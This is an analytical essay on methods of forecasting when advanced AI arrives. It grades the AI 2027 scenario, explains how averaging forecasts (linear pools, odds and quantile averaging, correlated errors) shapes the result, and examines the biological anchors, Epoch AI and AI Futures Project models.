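The AI 2027 scenario gives dates for many measurable things, so it is unusually easy to grade. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues found that progress was running at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 50%, events would take twice as long as the scenario predicted.

The range is wide because the result depends on what the graders count and how they average it. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions in the February grading were about computing power. Averaging by category, so that computing power counted only once, gave a pace of 58–66%. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower figures because both were more uncertain about how much ability a given amount of computing power produces than about the amount itself.

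Some of the February results were close to the scenario and others far behind:

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| 80% time horizon | The model's central path | 104% of the predicted pace |

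However, progress on time horizons was only 66% of the predicted pace when measured against the curve in the team's original graph, which contained an error.

For the August grading, the team dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025. SWE-bench had been one of the slowest measures, so dropping it raises the average and may explain part of the increase from February's 65%. The team also left out the scenario's figure for the computing budget of China's largest AI company because it had too little data on the actual budget.

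Uplift was well behind schedule, mainly because the team had lowered its estimate of the starting point. It now thinks AI was speeding up research less in early 2025 than it assumed when it wrote the scenario. The biggest error was in the forecast of public salience, or how much attention ordinary people pay to AI. The survey chosen to measure it showed no increase, though the team had the impression that far more people were talking about AI. Public attention is a fair test of the scenario as a whole, but a poor measure of how fast the technology is improving.

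Grading the scenario against the internal OpenAI time-horizon data that Naam analysed, instead of METR's benchmark, would give a slower pace.

A pace below 100% also doesn't mean that the scenario's writers were too optimistic. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, one of them suggested treating it as roughly the 80th percentile for speed. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was by then 2028, and other members had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. The scenario has AI reaching superintelligence by the end of 2027, 33 months after publication. At 70–90% of that pace, it would take 37 to 47 months and arrive between spring 2028 and spring 2029. If the current pace continued, the scenario would be too fast, Kokotajlo's median about right, and some of his colleagues' medians too late.

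### A longer record from energy technology

Forecasters of energy costs have had more time than AI forecasters to find out which methods were accurate. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested how well experts and trend models predicted the 2019 costs of six energy technologies, such as solar panels. They took the expert forecasts from earlier elicitations. For the models, they fitted trends to the data up to various past years and projected a range of costs for 2019 from each.

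They used two kinds of trend. Moore's law, in its general form, has costs falling at a steady rate over time. Wright's law has them falling as producers gain experience, by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles:

Moore: cost after t years = starting cost × e^(−rt)

Wright: cost = starting cost × (total production ÷ starting production)^(−b)

The data determine r and b. If b is 0.32, for example, costs fall by about 20% with every doubling of production.

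The models did better overall. Their ranges contained the actual 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their medians were closer to it. But both methods underestimated progress in almost every case, probably because, Meng and colleagues think, government policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector in ways that past data could not capture. In their comparison of 2030 cost forecasts for ten technologies, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models. Those narrower ranges look overconfident, given how often the experts' earlier ranges had missed the actual cost.

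This is good evidence for trusting a measured trend over expert opinion when the trend measures the thing being forecast. It applies directly to forecasting next year's time horizon, for example, but less well to forecasting the date of an Automated Coder, because someone still has to judge what time horizon such a system would need. The energy models didn't require a similar judgment because they used past costs to predict future costs.

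### How much a track record can prove

The AI questions overlap a great deal. Better reasoning models raised scores on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, lengthened time horizons and helped to solve open mathematics problems, so a forecaster who underestimated those models would have been wrong on all four. Statisticians can estimate how many independent tests a set of related questions is worth:

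effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of questions and ρ is the average correlation between the errors. If ρ were 0.7, for example, ten questions would provide only as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones. Todd's results are therefore strong evidence that most people underestimated progress in this period, but weak evidence that they generally do.

An earlier check reached a different result. AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, asked 352 researchers about 32 milestones. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their forecasts with events and judged that overall they had got the pace of progress "just right". Someone choosing whom to trust in 2023 could reasonably have chosen published AI researchers, whose next two surveys put the solution of a Millennium-type math problem decades away.

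A single outcome is also weak evidence about whether a probability estimate was sound. If a forecaster in early 2025 thought there was a one-in-five chance of progress this fast, their median forecast was too slow, but the one-in-five estimate could still have been sound. Checking it would take many similar forecasts about separate events.

Most of the scorers were grading themselves or people they agree with. Todd scored his own forecasts, the AI Futures Project scored its own scenario, and the State of AI Report scored its own predictions. They have been fairly candid about the results. Todd calls his mathematics forecast "woefully off", and Lifland and Kokotajlo chose the less flattering average. The choice of questions is a harder problem, because the scorers make it themselves and readers can't easily tell how much a different list would have changed the result.

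Almost all the settled questions were also about the next year or two. Dates for AGI depend much more on whether AI will greatly speed up AI research, and few forecasts about that can be scored yet. The best test so far is METR's November report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculate that it implies a 1.7-fold speed-up in AI progress, which is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their own model had implied a less than 4% chance of this. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Even people who take the feedback loop seriously seem to have underestimated it. But METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up, from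 all causes, were anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times, and a speed-up of 1.3 times would be within Greenblatt's range.

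## What does averaging forecasts do to the information in them?

No group of forecasters has been reliably the most accurate, so a reader may decide to average all the forecasts. Averaging usually improves accuracy, and economists have relied on it for decades. But different ways of averaging the same forecasts can give very different answers, and some produce a high-confidence date that none of the forecasters believes.

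### Averaging two probabilities

Suppose one forecaster gives a 90% chance that AI will reach some milestone by 2035, and a sceptic gives a 1% chance. The usual way to combine them is the linear pool, a weighted average of the probabilities. With equal weights:

linear pool = 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 1% = 45.5%

The main alternative is to average the odds, where the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen. A 90% chance is odds of 9, and a 1% chance is odds of 1/99. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product:

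pooled odds = √(9 × 1/99) = 0.30

pooled probability = 0.30 ÷ 1.30 = 23%

This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds, which *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls logarithmic pooling.

The two methods differ most in how they handle extreme answers. If the sceptic says 0.01% instead of 1%, the linear pool only falls from 45.5% to 45.0%, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 23% to 3%. This sensitivity is an advantage if the sceptic has strong evidence, but a drawback if the sceptic just picked a very small number. A single answer of exactly zero makes the geometric mean zero regardless of the other answers, which is why Adamczewski could not use it on the AI Impacts survey.

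Averaging odds works well when forecasters have different information about the same question. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* gives an example about a monster hiding under one of three beds. Suppose one witness gives the first bed a probability of 0.04% and splits the rest evenly between the other two, while another witness does the same for the second bed. Together, their evidence points strongly to the third bed, but linear pooling, which averages their probabilities, gives it only 49.98%. For three outcomes, logarithmic pooling takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each bed and rescales the results to add up to 100%, which gives the third bed about 95%.

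The linear pool suits a different situation, in which the forecasters hold rival theories and one of them is right. If each is equally likely to be right, the rules of probability require the linear pool's answer:

P(milestone) = P(optimist is right) × 90% + P(sceptic is right) × 1% = 45.5%

### Two camps, 20 years apart

The choice of method matters even more for dates. For example, forecasters might split into two equally large camps, an early camp that expects the milestone in 2028 and a late camp that expects it in 2048. Each camp's probabilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two years, so each is fairly sure of its date.

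Quantile averaging averages the dates that the camps give for each percentile. The early camp's 25th percentile is 2026.7 and the late camp's is 2046.7, so the pooled 25th percentile is 2036.7. Doing this for every percentile produces a bell curve centred on 2038, again with a standard deviation of two years. The linear pool instead averages the two camps' probabilities for each year, which produces peaks at 2028 and 2048.

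| | Early camp | Late camp | Quantile average | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2028 | 2048 | 2038 | 2038 |
| Standard deviation | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 10.2 years |
| 25th percentile | 2026.7 | 2046.7 | 2036.7 | 2028 |
| 75th percentile | 2029.3 | 2049.3 | 2039.3 | 2048 |
| Chance by 2030 | 84% | Almost 0 | 0.003% | 42% |
| Chance between 2035 and 2041 | 0.02% | 0.02% | 87% | 0.02% |

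The quantile average assigns 87% probability to a period that both camps almost rule out. Averaging the odds year by year does even worse here. The resulting forecast also centres on 2038, but its standard deviation is only about 0.7 years, which makes it narrower than either camp's forecast.

The linear pool's standard deviation of 10.2 years comes from a general rule about variance, which is the standard deviation squared. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. For the early camp, the squared distance from the pooled mean of 2038 averages 2² + 10², because the camp's dates vary around 2028 and 2028 is itself ten years from 2038. The late camp's figure is the same. In general:

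total variance = average variance within the camps + variance between their means

= 4 + 100 = 104

The linear pool has a variance of 104, so its standard deviation is about 10.2. Disagreement between the camps accounts for 96% of that variance, and quantile averaging removes that entire share. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) shows that the linear pool is also at least as spread out as the quantile average on several other measures, with exceptions that rarely arise in practice.

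Publishing the standard deviation along with the mean does not fully solve the problem. A single forecaster whose bell curve had the same mean (2038) and standard deviation (10.2 years) as the linear pool would give a 23% chance of arrival between 2035 and 2041, while the pool gives 0.02%. Readers need to see the whole distribution, or at least to know that it has two peaks.

*Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023), a paper by epidemiologists and ecologists, argues that the choice of method should depend on why the forecasts differ. If each forecast describes a possible future, the differences between them are real uncertainty, and the linear pool keeps them. If the forecasts are all noisy estimates of one distribution, the differences are errors, and quantile averaging cancels them. The epidemiologists needed such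 a rule because they often can't test their methods against outcomes, a problem AGI forecasters share.

Epidemiologists have tested these methods, with mixed results. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* (Shandross, Howerton and colleagues, 2026) reports that in short-term forecasts, linear pools tend to give ranges that are too wide. For longer-term predictions of COVID-19, though, a linear pool that left out some extreme values did best, because the individual models were more overconfident over longer periods. Forecasts of AGI look more like the longer-term case, since forecasters have had little feedback to correct their confidence.

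Some researchers take the median forecaster's answer at each percentile instead of the mean, as the LEAP panel does for its AGI dates. This limits the effect of a few extreme answers, but the result can be unstable when opinion is split. If 51 forecasters are in the early camp and 49 are in the late camp, the median forecast is centered on 2028, with a standard deviation of two years. If two people move from the early camp to the late camp, the median forecast's center shifts to 2048, while the linear pool's mean moves by less than five months.

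### Learning from new evidence

A pooled probability doesn't tell its users how to revise it. Suppose an optimistic camp gives a milestone a 90% chance and a sceptical camp gives it 10%, so that the linear pool is 50%. Then new evidence appears that is four times likelier if the optimists' theory is right. By Bayes' rule, the weight on the optimists rises from 0.5 to 0.8:

new weight = (0.5 × 4) ÷ (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.8

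new pool = 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%

This assumes that the evidence only helps to show which theory is right and does not change either camp's own probability. Someone who knew only the original 50% could not do the calculation, because the same figure can come from camps that disagree a great deal or not at all:

| Optimists | Sceptics | Pool before | Pool after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
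| 70% | 30% | 50% | 62% |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 74% |
| 100% | 0% | 50% | 80% |

An example with dates shows what averaging loses. Suppose the milestone has not been reached by 2034. The early camp had given only about a 0.1% chance that it would take this long, while the late camp had been sure it would. Anyone who kept the two camps' forecasts separate would now put almost all the weight on the late camp and expect the milestone in 2048. Someone who kept only the quantile average would not be surprised, since it gave just a 2% chance of arrival by 2034, and would still expect the milestone in 2038.

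*Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, describes this way of updating as Bayesian model averaging and points out that it implicitly assumes one of the models is true. As data accumulate, nearly all the weight goes to whichever model fits best, even if every model is wrong. If the milestone were going to arrive in 2038, someone who updated this way would, by 2034, be almost certain that the 2048 forecast was correct, but the quantile average would turn out to be right. A forecaster can guard against this by reserving some weight for the possibility that neither camp is right, though the existing forecasts are little help in deciding how much.

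### When agreement means little

Three forecasters who independently arrive at 2030 provide much better evidence than one. If they all extended the same trend, they provide hardly more than one, because anything that makes one of them wrong will probably make the others wrong too. The formula that reduced ten related forecasting questions to 1.4 independent ones also applies to forecasters. Suppose n forecasts have the same typical error, s, and each pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of the error in their average is:

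variance of the average = (s² ÷ n) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the forecasts were independent, ρ would be zero and the variance would be s² ÷ n. The effective number of independent forecasts is therefore n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ). For three forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.8, that is 3 ÷ 2.6, or about 1.15. If each forecast has a typical error of five years, averaging three independent ones would reduce it to 2.9 years, but averaging these three reduces it only to 4.7. Adding more forecasts of the same kind barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ. At a correlation of 0.8, even a thousand forecasts would be equivalent to fewer than 1.25 independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that dependence often limits the value of extra sources in this way.

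Nobody can measure how correlated the errors in AGI forecasts are, because the errors are unknown. A reader can only judge the correlation from how much the forecasters have in common. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* (Zellner, Abbas and colleagues, 2021) lists common sources of information and similar education among the main obstacles to combining people's judgements. AI forecasters mostly use the same data and often use one another's models.

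Competition can reduce the problem. Zellner and colleagues describe research showing that forecasters who compete to be the most accurate have a reason to give extra weight to information only they have. Their forecasts then become less alike, which can make the average more accurate. Deference makes forecasts more alike. When Kokotajlo partly deferred to two other researchers on coding uplift, his own forecast may have improved, but anyone averaging the three forecasts would have gained less from including his.

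Disagreement between forecasters who have the same evidence can be informative. If two people have studied the same METR data and their forecasts still differ by 20 years, the gap probably comes from their theories of AI progress rather than from chance differences in the facts they have seen. That is a reason not to average the gap away as noise.

### The evidence for averaging

The best-known case for averaging comes from a 1906 competition to guess the weight of an ox. The statistician Francis Galton found that the average of 787 guesses was remarkably close to the true weight. In 1969, Bates and Granger worked out how to choose the best weights for two forecasts. If the forecasts are unbiased, with typical errors s₁ and s₂ and correlation ρ between those errors, the best weight on the first is:

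weight = (s₂² − ρs₁s₂) ÷ (s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂)

Suppose one forecast has a typical error of two years and another of four. If the errors are independent, the better forecast should get a weight of 0.8, and the combined error is 1.8 years, smaller than either. If the correlation is 0.5, the better forecast gets a weight of 1 and the other adds nothing. At higher correlations, the worse forecast gets a negative weight.

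Later research supports averaging in general but not elaborate weights. Clemen's 1989 review, quoted in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, called the results "virtually unanimous" in finding that combining predictions makes them more accurate. Wang and colleagues report that equal-weight averages often outperform weights that should in theory do better, which economists call the forecast combination puzzle. In a recent large forecasting competition, a plain average of forecasting methods came third for yearly data. The usual explanation for the puzzle is that forecasters have to estimate the best weights from past errors, and mistakes in those estimates reduce accuracy by more than the weighting improves it. For AGI there are no past errors from which to estimate weights, so the case against elaborate statistical weights is even stronger.

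Averaging can fail when the individual forecasts are poor. Shandross and colleagues mention a study of West Nile virus in which the historical average number of cases was a better prediction than most of the models' forecasts, and better than the average of those models' forecasts.

Much of this evidence also concerns quantities such as economic growth, for which forecasters care about the typical size of an error. An average can do well on that measure without ever being close to the true value. If one of the two camps is right, answering 2038 gives an average squared error of 104, compared with 204 for always answering 2028. But 2028 will be within three years of the true date 43% of the time, and 2038 only 0.02% of the time. Which answer is better depends on what the forecast is for.

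Another difficulty is that a weighted average of different calibrated probability forecasts is itself uncalibrated. Forecasters are calibrated if the events they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Ranjan and Gneiting showed this loss of calibration for single events in *Combining probability forecasts* (2010), and *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) extends the analysis to whole distributions, such as a forecast of dates.

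Averaging can make a forecast too cautious because each forecaster leaves room for doubt that the others' information would largely remove. In a simple example, an event has a 50% chance of happening, and two forecasters each receive an independent clue that is right 80% of the time. Each will forecast either 80% or 20%, and each is calibrated. When both forecast 80%, the linear pool and the geometric mean of odds both give 80%. But each clue multiplies the odds by four, so together they make the odds 16 to 1, a probability of 94%.

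Ranjan and Gneiting's remedy is to adjust the linear pool with a curve that pushes probabilities away from the middle. One curve of this type is:

adjusted probability = 10p³ − 15p⁴ + 6p⁵

The adjustment turns 80% into 94% and leaves 50% unchanged, which is correct in the example. But if both forecasters had received the same clue, 80% would have been correct and the adjustment would have made the pooled forecast overconfident. The right adjustment therefore depends on how much information the forecasters share.

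Statisticians choose the curve by checking earlier forecasts against outcomes. Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, developed a version that updates as new results come in, and tested it on nine exchange rates and US inflation. Accuracy improved most clearly where the original forecasts were badly calibrated. Nobody can fit such a curve to AGI forecasts, because AGI will arrive at most once. Forecasters could fit one to shorter-range questions, such as next year's benchmark scores, and apply it to AGI forecasts, but they would have to assume that people make the same kinds of errors in both.

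The linear pool's extra width can also be useful. People are often overconfident, as the experts who forecast energy costs seem to have been, and disagreement between forecasters widens the pooled range and brings it closer to the right width. This works only if they disagree, because overconfident experts who all give the same date will produce an overconfident pool.

### Keith's objection

All these methods assume that the forecasts should be combined. David Keith, who had helped to collect the judgements of climate experts, questioned this assumption in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* (Keith, 1996). He argued that difficulty in combining experts' opinions should be a "warning flag", and that analysts should respond by finding another way to study the policy question rather than looking for a better formula.

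The objection is most convincing when experts use different models of how the world works. A pooled distribution then represents nobody's model, and there is no obvious way to choose the weights. Counting experts doesn't give the right weights, because the share of experts who hold a theory is not the probability that it's true. If nine out of ten forecasters use one model and the other forecaster uses a different one, weighting them equally gives the popular model 90% of the pool, even though the nine together may have little more evidence than any one of them.

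Keith also thought much climate policy analysis seemed designed for a decision-maker who did not exist, a "benevolent world dictator" weighing the costs and benefits for the entire planet. Such analysis requires one combined judgement at every step, from emissions to damage, and encourages analysts to leave out how much the problem varies from place to place. He expected less ambitious analyses to give more robust results and be more useful to their actual readers.

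The main reply is that a decision may need a single probability anyway. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* argues that decisions should use all the available information, so people should combine the distributions from their sources into one. The reason for combining can also be practical. In health economics, analysts often need experts' views on patient survival as one input to a larger model. *Direct Incorporation of Expert Opinion into Parametric Survival Models* accepts that it is sometimes reasonable to show decision-makers each expert's view separately. But when the other inputs are also uncertain, running the model for every combination of views may not be feasible.

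Suppose a government can spend $10 million on a programme that will save $30 million if the milestone in the two-camp example arrives by 2030, and nothing otherwise. The programme is worth funding if the probability of arrival by then is above one in three. The early camp gives 84% and would fund it, while the late camp gives almost zero and would not. The government still has to decide, even if it refuses to combine the two views. If it turns the programme down on financial grounds, it is acting as though the probability were below one in three.

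With equal weights, the linear pool gives 42%, so the government should fund the programme, but the quantile average gives 0.003%, so it shouldn't. If the government believes that one camp is right but doesn't know which, the linear pool is the correct choice, for the same reason as in the example of the optimist and the sceptic.

Keeping the camps separate would still help. Since the late camp's probability is almost zero, the pooled probability is about 84% of the weight on the early camp, and it exceeds one in three whenever that weight is above about 40%. Two officials who put the early camp's chance of being right at 45% and 80% could therefore agree to fund the programme without settling their disagreement about AI.

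## How do published AI forecasts combine their inputs?

The pooling rules in the previous section apply to finished forecasts, but AI forecasters must first turn trends, opinions and spending plans into compatible quantities. Most forecasters pool some of these quantities, multiply others and then adjust the result by hand. Judgement can enter at any of these steps, including those that look like measurement.

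### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, forecast when "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. The forecast depended on how much computation training such a system would take. Nobody could measure that, so Cotra looked for comparisons in nature, which she called biological anchors.

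One anchor was the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime. Another was all the computation in the evolution of the human brain. Others were estimates of how much training a neural network might need if it had as many parameters as the brain or the genome. Epoch AI's 2023 review of AI forecasts gives the range as 10²⁴ calculations, at the low end of the lifetime anchor, to 10⁵², at the high end of the evolution anchor. The two ends are 93 doublings apart, so if the computing power available for training doubled every year, it would take 93 years to get from one to the other.

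Cotra combined the anchors using subjective weights. She gave 65% to the anchors that used the size of the brain, 10% each to the genome and evolution, and 5% to the lifetime anchor. The last 10% covered the possibility that none of them would be enough. The result is a linear pool:

chance by year t = sum of (anchor's weight × chance that affordable compute in year t meets that anchor's requirement)

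Cotra projected affordable compute from two trends, the falling price of computing and companies' growing willingness to pay for it. A third trend, algorithmic progress, lowered the amount of compute required. She therefore used judgement to estimate the initial requirement and trends to estimate when developers could afford to meet it. She did not use stated plans directly, because no developer in 2020 had announced a budget on the scale the forecast needed, so she projected the spending herself. Her model gave an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a median of 2052.

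The biggest known error was in algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute requirement every two to three years. In 2024, researchers led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated that for language models it had been halving about every eight months. Over five years, that rate cuts the requirement about 180-fold, compared with fourfold if it halves every two and a half years. The low end of the lifetime anchor erred in the other direction, by setting the requirement too low. By most outside estimates, OpenAI used more than 10²⁴ calculations to train GPT-4, which did not transform the economy.

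Two years after the original report, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI 12 years earlier, to 2040. She had adopted a less demanding definition of the term, and she now thought it more likely that scaling up existing methods would be enough. She still used the same model, so the shift came from changes to its inputs.

### Epoch AI's two medians

Epoch AI pooled ten forecasts in its review, including one from Cotra's model. Five came from explicit models and five from people's judgement. Eight staff members weighted each model by how likely its assumptions were to be essentially accurate, and each judgement-based forecast by how well calibrated its source was likely to be. Epoch AI then averaged the weights.

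| Forecast | Group | Median | Weight within group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Model | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors | Model | After 2100 | 0.28 |
| Phase transitions | Model | After 2100 | 0.16 |
| Whole brain emulation | Model | 2064 | 0.03 |
| Insights-based model | Model | After 3000 | 0.03 |
| Samotsvety, a team of eight forecasters | Judgement | 2043 | 0.40 |
| Metaculus | Judgement | 2039 | 0.23 |
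| Cotra's personal forecast | Judgement | 2040 | 0.17 |
| Holden Karnofsky | Judgement | 2060 | 0.12 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | Judgement | 2059 | 0.08 |

Semi-informative priors, by Tom Davidson, ignores what AI can do and treats the history of AI research as a series of failed attempts to build artificial general intelligence. The simplest version uses Laplace's rule, which after n failures gives the next attempt a 1 ÷ (n + 2) chance of success. Counting one attempt a year from 1956 to 2020 gives 64 failures and a 1 in 66 chance of success the following year. Davidson considered a family of such rules, partly because Laplace's version implies that the first attempt had a 50% chance of success.

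Epoch AI pooled model-based and judgement-based forecasts differently. It used a linear pool for the models because they start from competing assumptions, so the weights can represent the probability that each set of assumptions is right. For the judgement-based forecasts, it used the geometric mean of odds because each forecast was already someone's overall view. The resulting medians were 2089 for the models and 2045 for the judgement-based forecasts.

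A rough check supports both figures. Applying the weights to the models' published probabilities gives a 51% chance by 2100, so the median should fall somewhat before then. Epoch AI got 54% because it fitted a smooth curve to each forecast before pooling. Averaging the odds of the judgement-based forecasts gives 57% by 2050, which matches the published figure and is consistent with a median a few years earlier.

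Epoch AI did not publish the midpoint between the two medians, 2067, which would have been hard to interpret. An equal-weight linear pool of the two groups gives a probability of 42% by 2050 and 71% by 2100, which puts the median at around 2060 instead. The midpoint would also have counted some evidence twice, because Cotra's personal forecast comes from the biological anchors model and the other forecasters could take that model into account too. Epoch AI describes the models as roughly "prior-forming" and the judgements as "posterior-forming", meaning that the models provide a starting point and the judgements are what people concluded after considering everything else. Averaging the two partly undoes that further thinking.

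The 2089 date also depended on how staff weighted the models. One staff member gave biological anchors 83% of the weight among the models, and another gave them 14%. The models imply about a two-in-three chance of transformative AI by 2100 with the first person's weights, and about a one-in-three chance with the second person's. Epoch AI warned that its pooled dates were sensitive to the weights, and even more so to the pooling method.

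### Three ways to place an Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project's model works more like Cotra's than like Epoch AI's review. It simulates the growth of effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) to estimate when there will be enough for an Automated Coder. Unlike Cotra's model, it accounts for AI speeding up research on algorithms.

The required level is again the hard part. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues added two ways of estimating it to the original one, which used METR's time horizons:

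| Method | Series to extrapolate | Main guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | METR's measurements | The time horizon required, and how sharply the trend bends upwards |
| Coding uplift | Estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers | Present uplift and its doubling time |
| Revenue | Annualised revenue of the leading AI developer | The revenue at which a company would just have built an Automated Coder |

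The revenue method starts from the fact that revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The project estimates that the index is rising by 15 points a year, which would mean tenfold revenue growth annually. But its forecasters expect a slowdown soon, so they use a current growth rate of five- to sevenfold a year. If, for example, an Automated Coder required ten times today's revenue, the wait would be 12 months at tenfold annual growth and 17 months at fivefold. Revenue also depends on business decisions, since a company can earn more without a better model by moving computing power from research to serving customers.

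Each forecaster runs the three methods separately and chooses their weights, and the model combines the results into a linear pool. The AI Futures Project gives uplift the most weight because the level of uplift that an Automated Coder implies is clearer and the trend looks closer to exponential, although time horizons are easier to measure.

Developers' spending plans enter the forecast separately, through the projected growth in computing power that all three methods use. Brendan Halstead noted in August 2026 that these projections dated from December 2025 and that he now expected more capital spending.

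### From 2x to 20x

The project also published a simpler version of the uplift method that a reader can work through by hand. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference to programmers' speed, so the quantity that grows exponentially is the uplift minus 1. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months:

doublings = log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) = 4.25

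months to go = 4.25 × 5 = 21

Twenty-one months from August 2026 is May 2028. Changing one number at a time shows how much each matters:

| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Doublings | Months | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 4, from Anthropic's staff survey | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
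| Doubling time of 3.5 months, from Anthropic's staff surveys | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Required uplift of 32, the full model's median | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

Kokotajlo's starting value of 2 is a compromise between the staff's estimate of 4 and lower figures. METR's study measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research privately estimated 1.7 for AI research and development as a whole, and coding uplift is presumably higher.

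The doubling time is harder to defend as a measurement. It comes from the two staff surveys in which the estimate rose from 1.25 to 4, but the first figure was a median among people chosen from the company's 30 heaviest users of its coding tool, and the second was a geometric mean. Uplift minus 1 rose from 0.25 to 3 in seven months, which is 3.6 doublings, or about one every two months. The second survey concerned the Mythos preview, which was unusually far ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, so the project instead used the date when a model that capable would have arrived on trend. This lengthened the interval to about a year and the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then raised the doubling time to five months, partly in deference to Greenblatt and Lifland.

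The project accepts that staff probably overestimate their uplift, but argues that a constant bias would not affect the doubling time. This is right if staff always exaggerate the gain by the same proportion. But the result is very sensitive to the first survey, where the gain was small. If the true uplift at that time was 1.5 instead of 1.25, the gain rose only sixfold, and the adjusted doubling time becomes 4.8 months.

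In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that also relied on a staff survey. It concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its sample size and framing, and because people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. Direct measurement also has problems. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that many developers now run AI agents on several tasks at once, so timing each task no longer shows how much work the developers get done.

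Self-reported productivity gains kept rising after the August forecast. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic staff using its most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the figure they gave for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These figures came from interviews and informal polls. METR estimated that Anthropic's overall progress was only about two times as fast.

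The two numbers can both be right, because faster work on one part of a project doesn't speed up the rest. In a July note, METR (2026) models research output using a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining inputs. If β is the share of time that researchers spend on coding, and nothing except coding gets faster, then:

research uplift = (coding uplift)^β

For a researcher who spends half their time coding, a coding uplift of 4 doubles research output, and an uplift of 20 multiplies it by only about 4.5. These estimates are conservative because AI also helps with other work. Since coding uplift and overall productivity differ, a forecaster can't use a survey about general productivity to measure coding uplift.

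### Three methods and one forecaster

Kokotajlo said he chose his estimates for all three methods without working out the results in advance. He then found that the methods "gave basically the same answer, independently", and took their agreement as a reason to be slightly more confident.

Not looking at the results prevents a forecaster from adjusting one method until it matches another, but it doesn't make the methods independent. Someone who thinks an Automated Coder is close will tend to choose high present values, fast growth and low requirements, whether the series is time horizons, uplift or revenue. The project acknowledges in a footnote that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland did look at the results of the simple uplift method before choosing his uplift estimates.

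The methods also share a simulation. Each method sets the level of ability at which an Automated Coder arrives, and the simulation calculates how long AI takes to reach that level. Suppose the three methods set the level at 20, 21 and 22 points above current models on the Epoch index. If AI gains 15 points a year, it reaches these levels in 16, 17 and 18 months. If growth slows to 10 points a year, it takes 24, 25 and 26 months. The three dates span about two months in both cases, so their agreement provides no evidence about whether growth will slow.

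Comparing the forecasters with one another is a better test. All three had the same methods available in August, but their final forecasts for an Automated Coder were far apart:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

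Kokotajlo's methods gave him similar dates, but the medians of three people using the same methods spanned more than two years. If the data largely determined the answer, those medians should have been closer. Some of the gap comes from adjustments the forecasters made afterwards, but it still suggests that the agreement Kokotajlo noticed reflects his outlook more than the methods. The dependence formula in the previous section implies that three such closely related estimates may be worth little more than one.

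Because the three methods give nearly the same date, Kokotajlo's forecast would change little even if he had weighted them badly.

### Adjusting the model's output

The dates in that table are all-things-considered forecasts. Kokotajlo changed his model's output least. He narrowed the distribution slightly because the methods agreed. He also moved it one month earlier because events were following the AI 2027 scenario at about 75% of its pace, which pointed to mid-2027. He described this as another case of convergence, although he had helped write the scenario.

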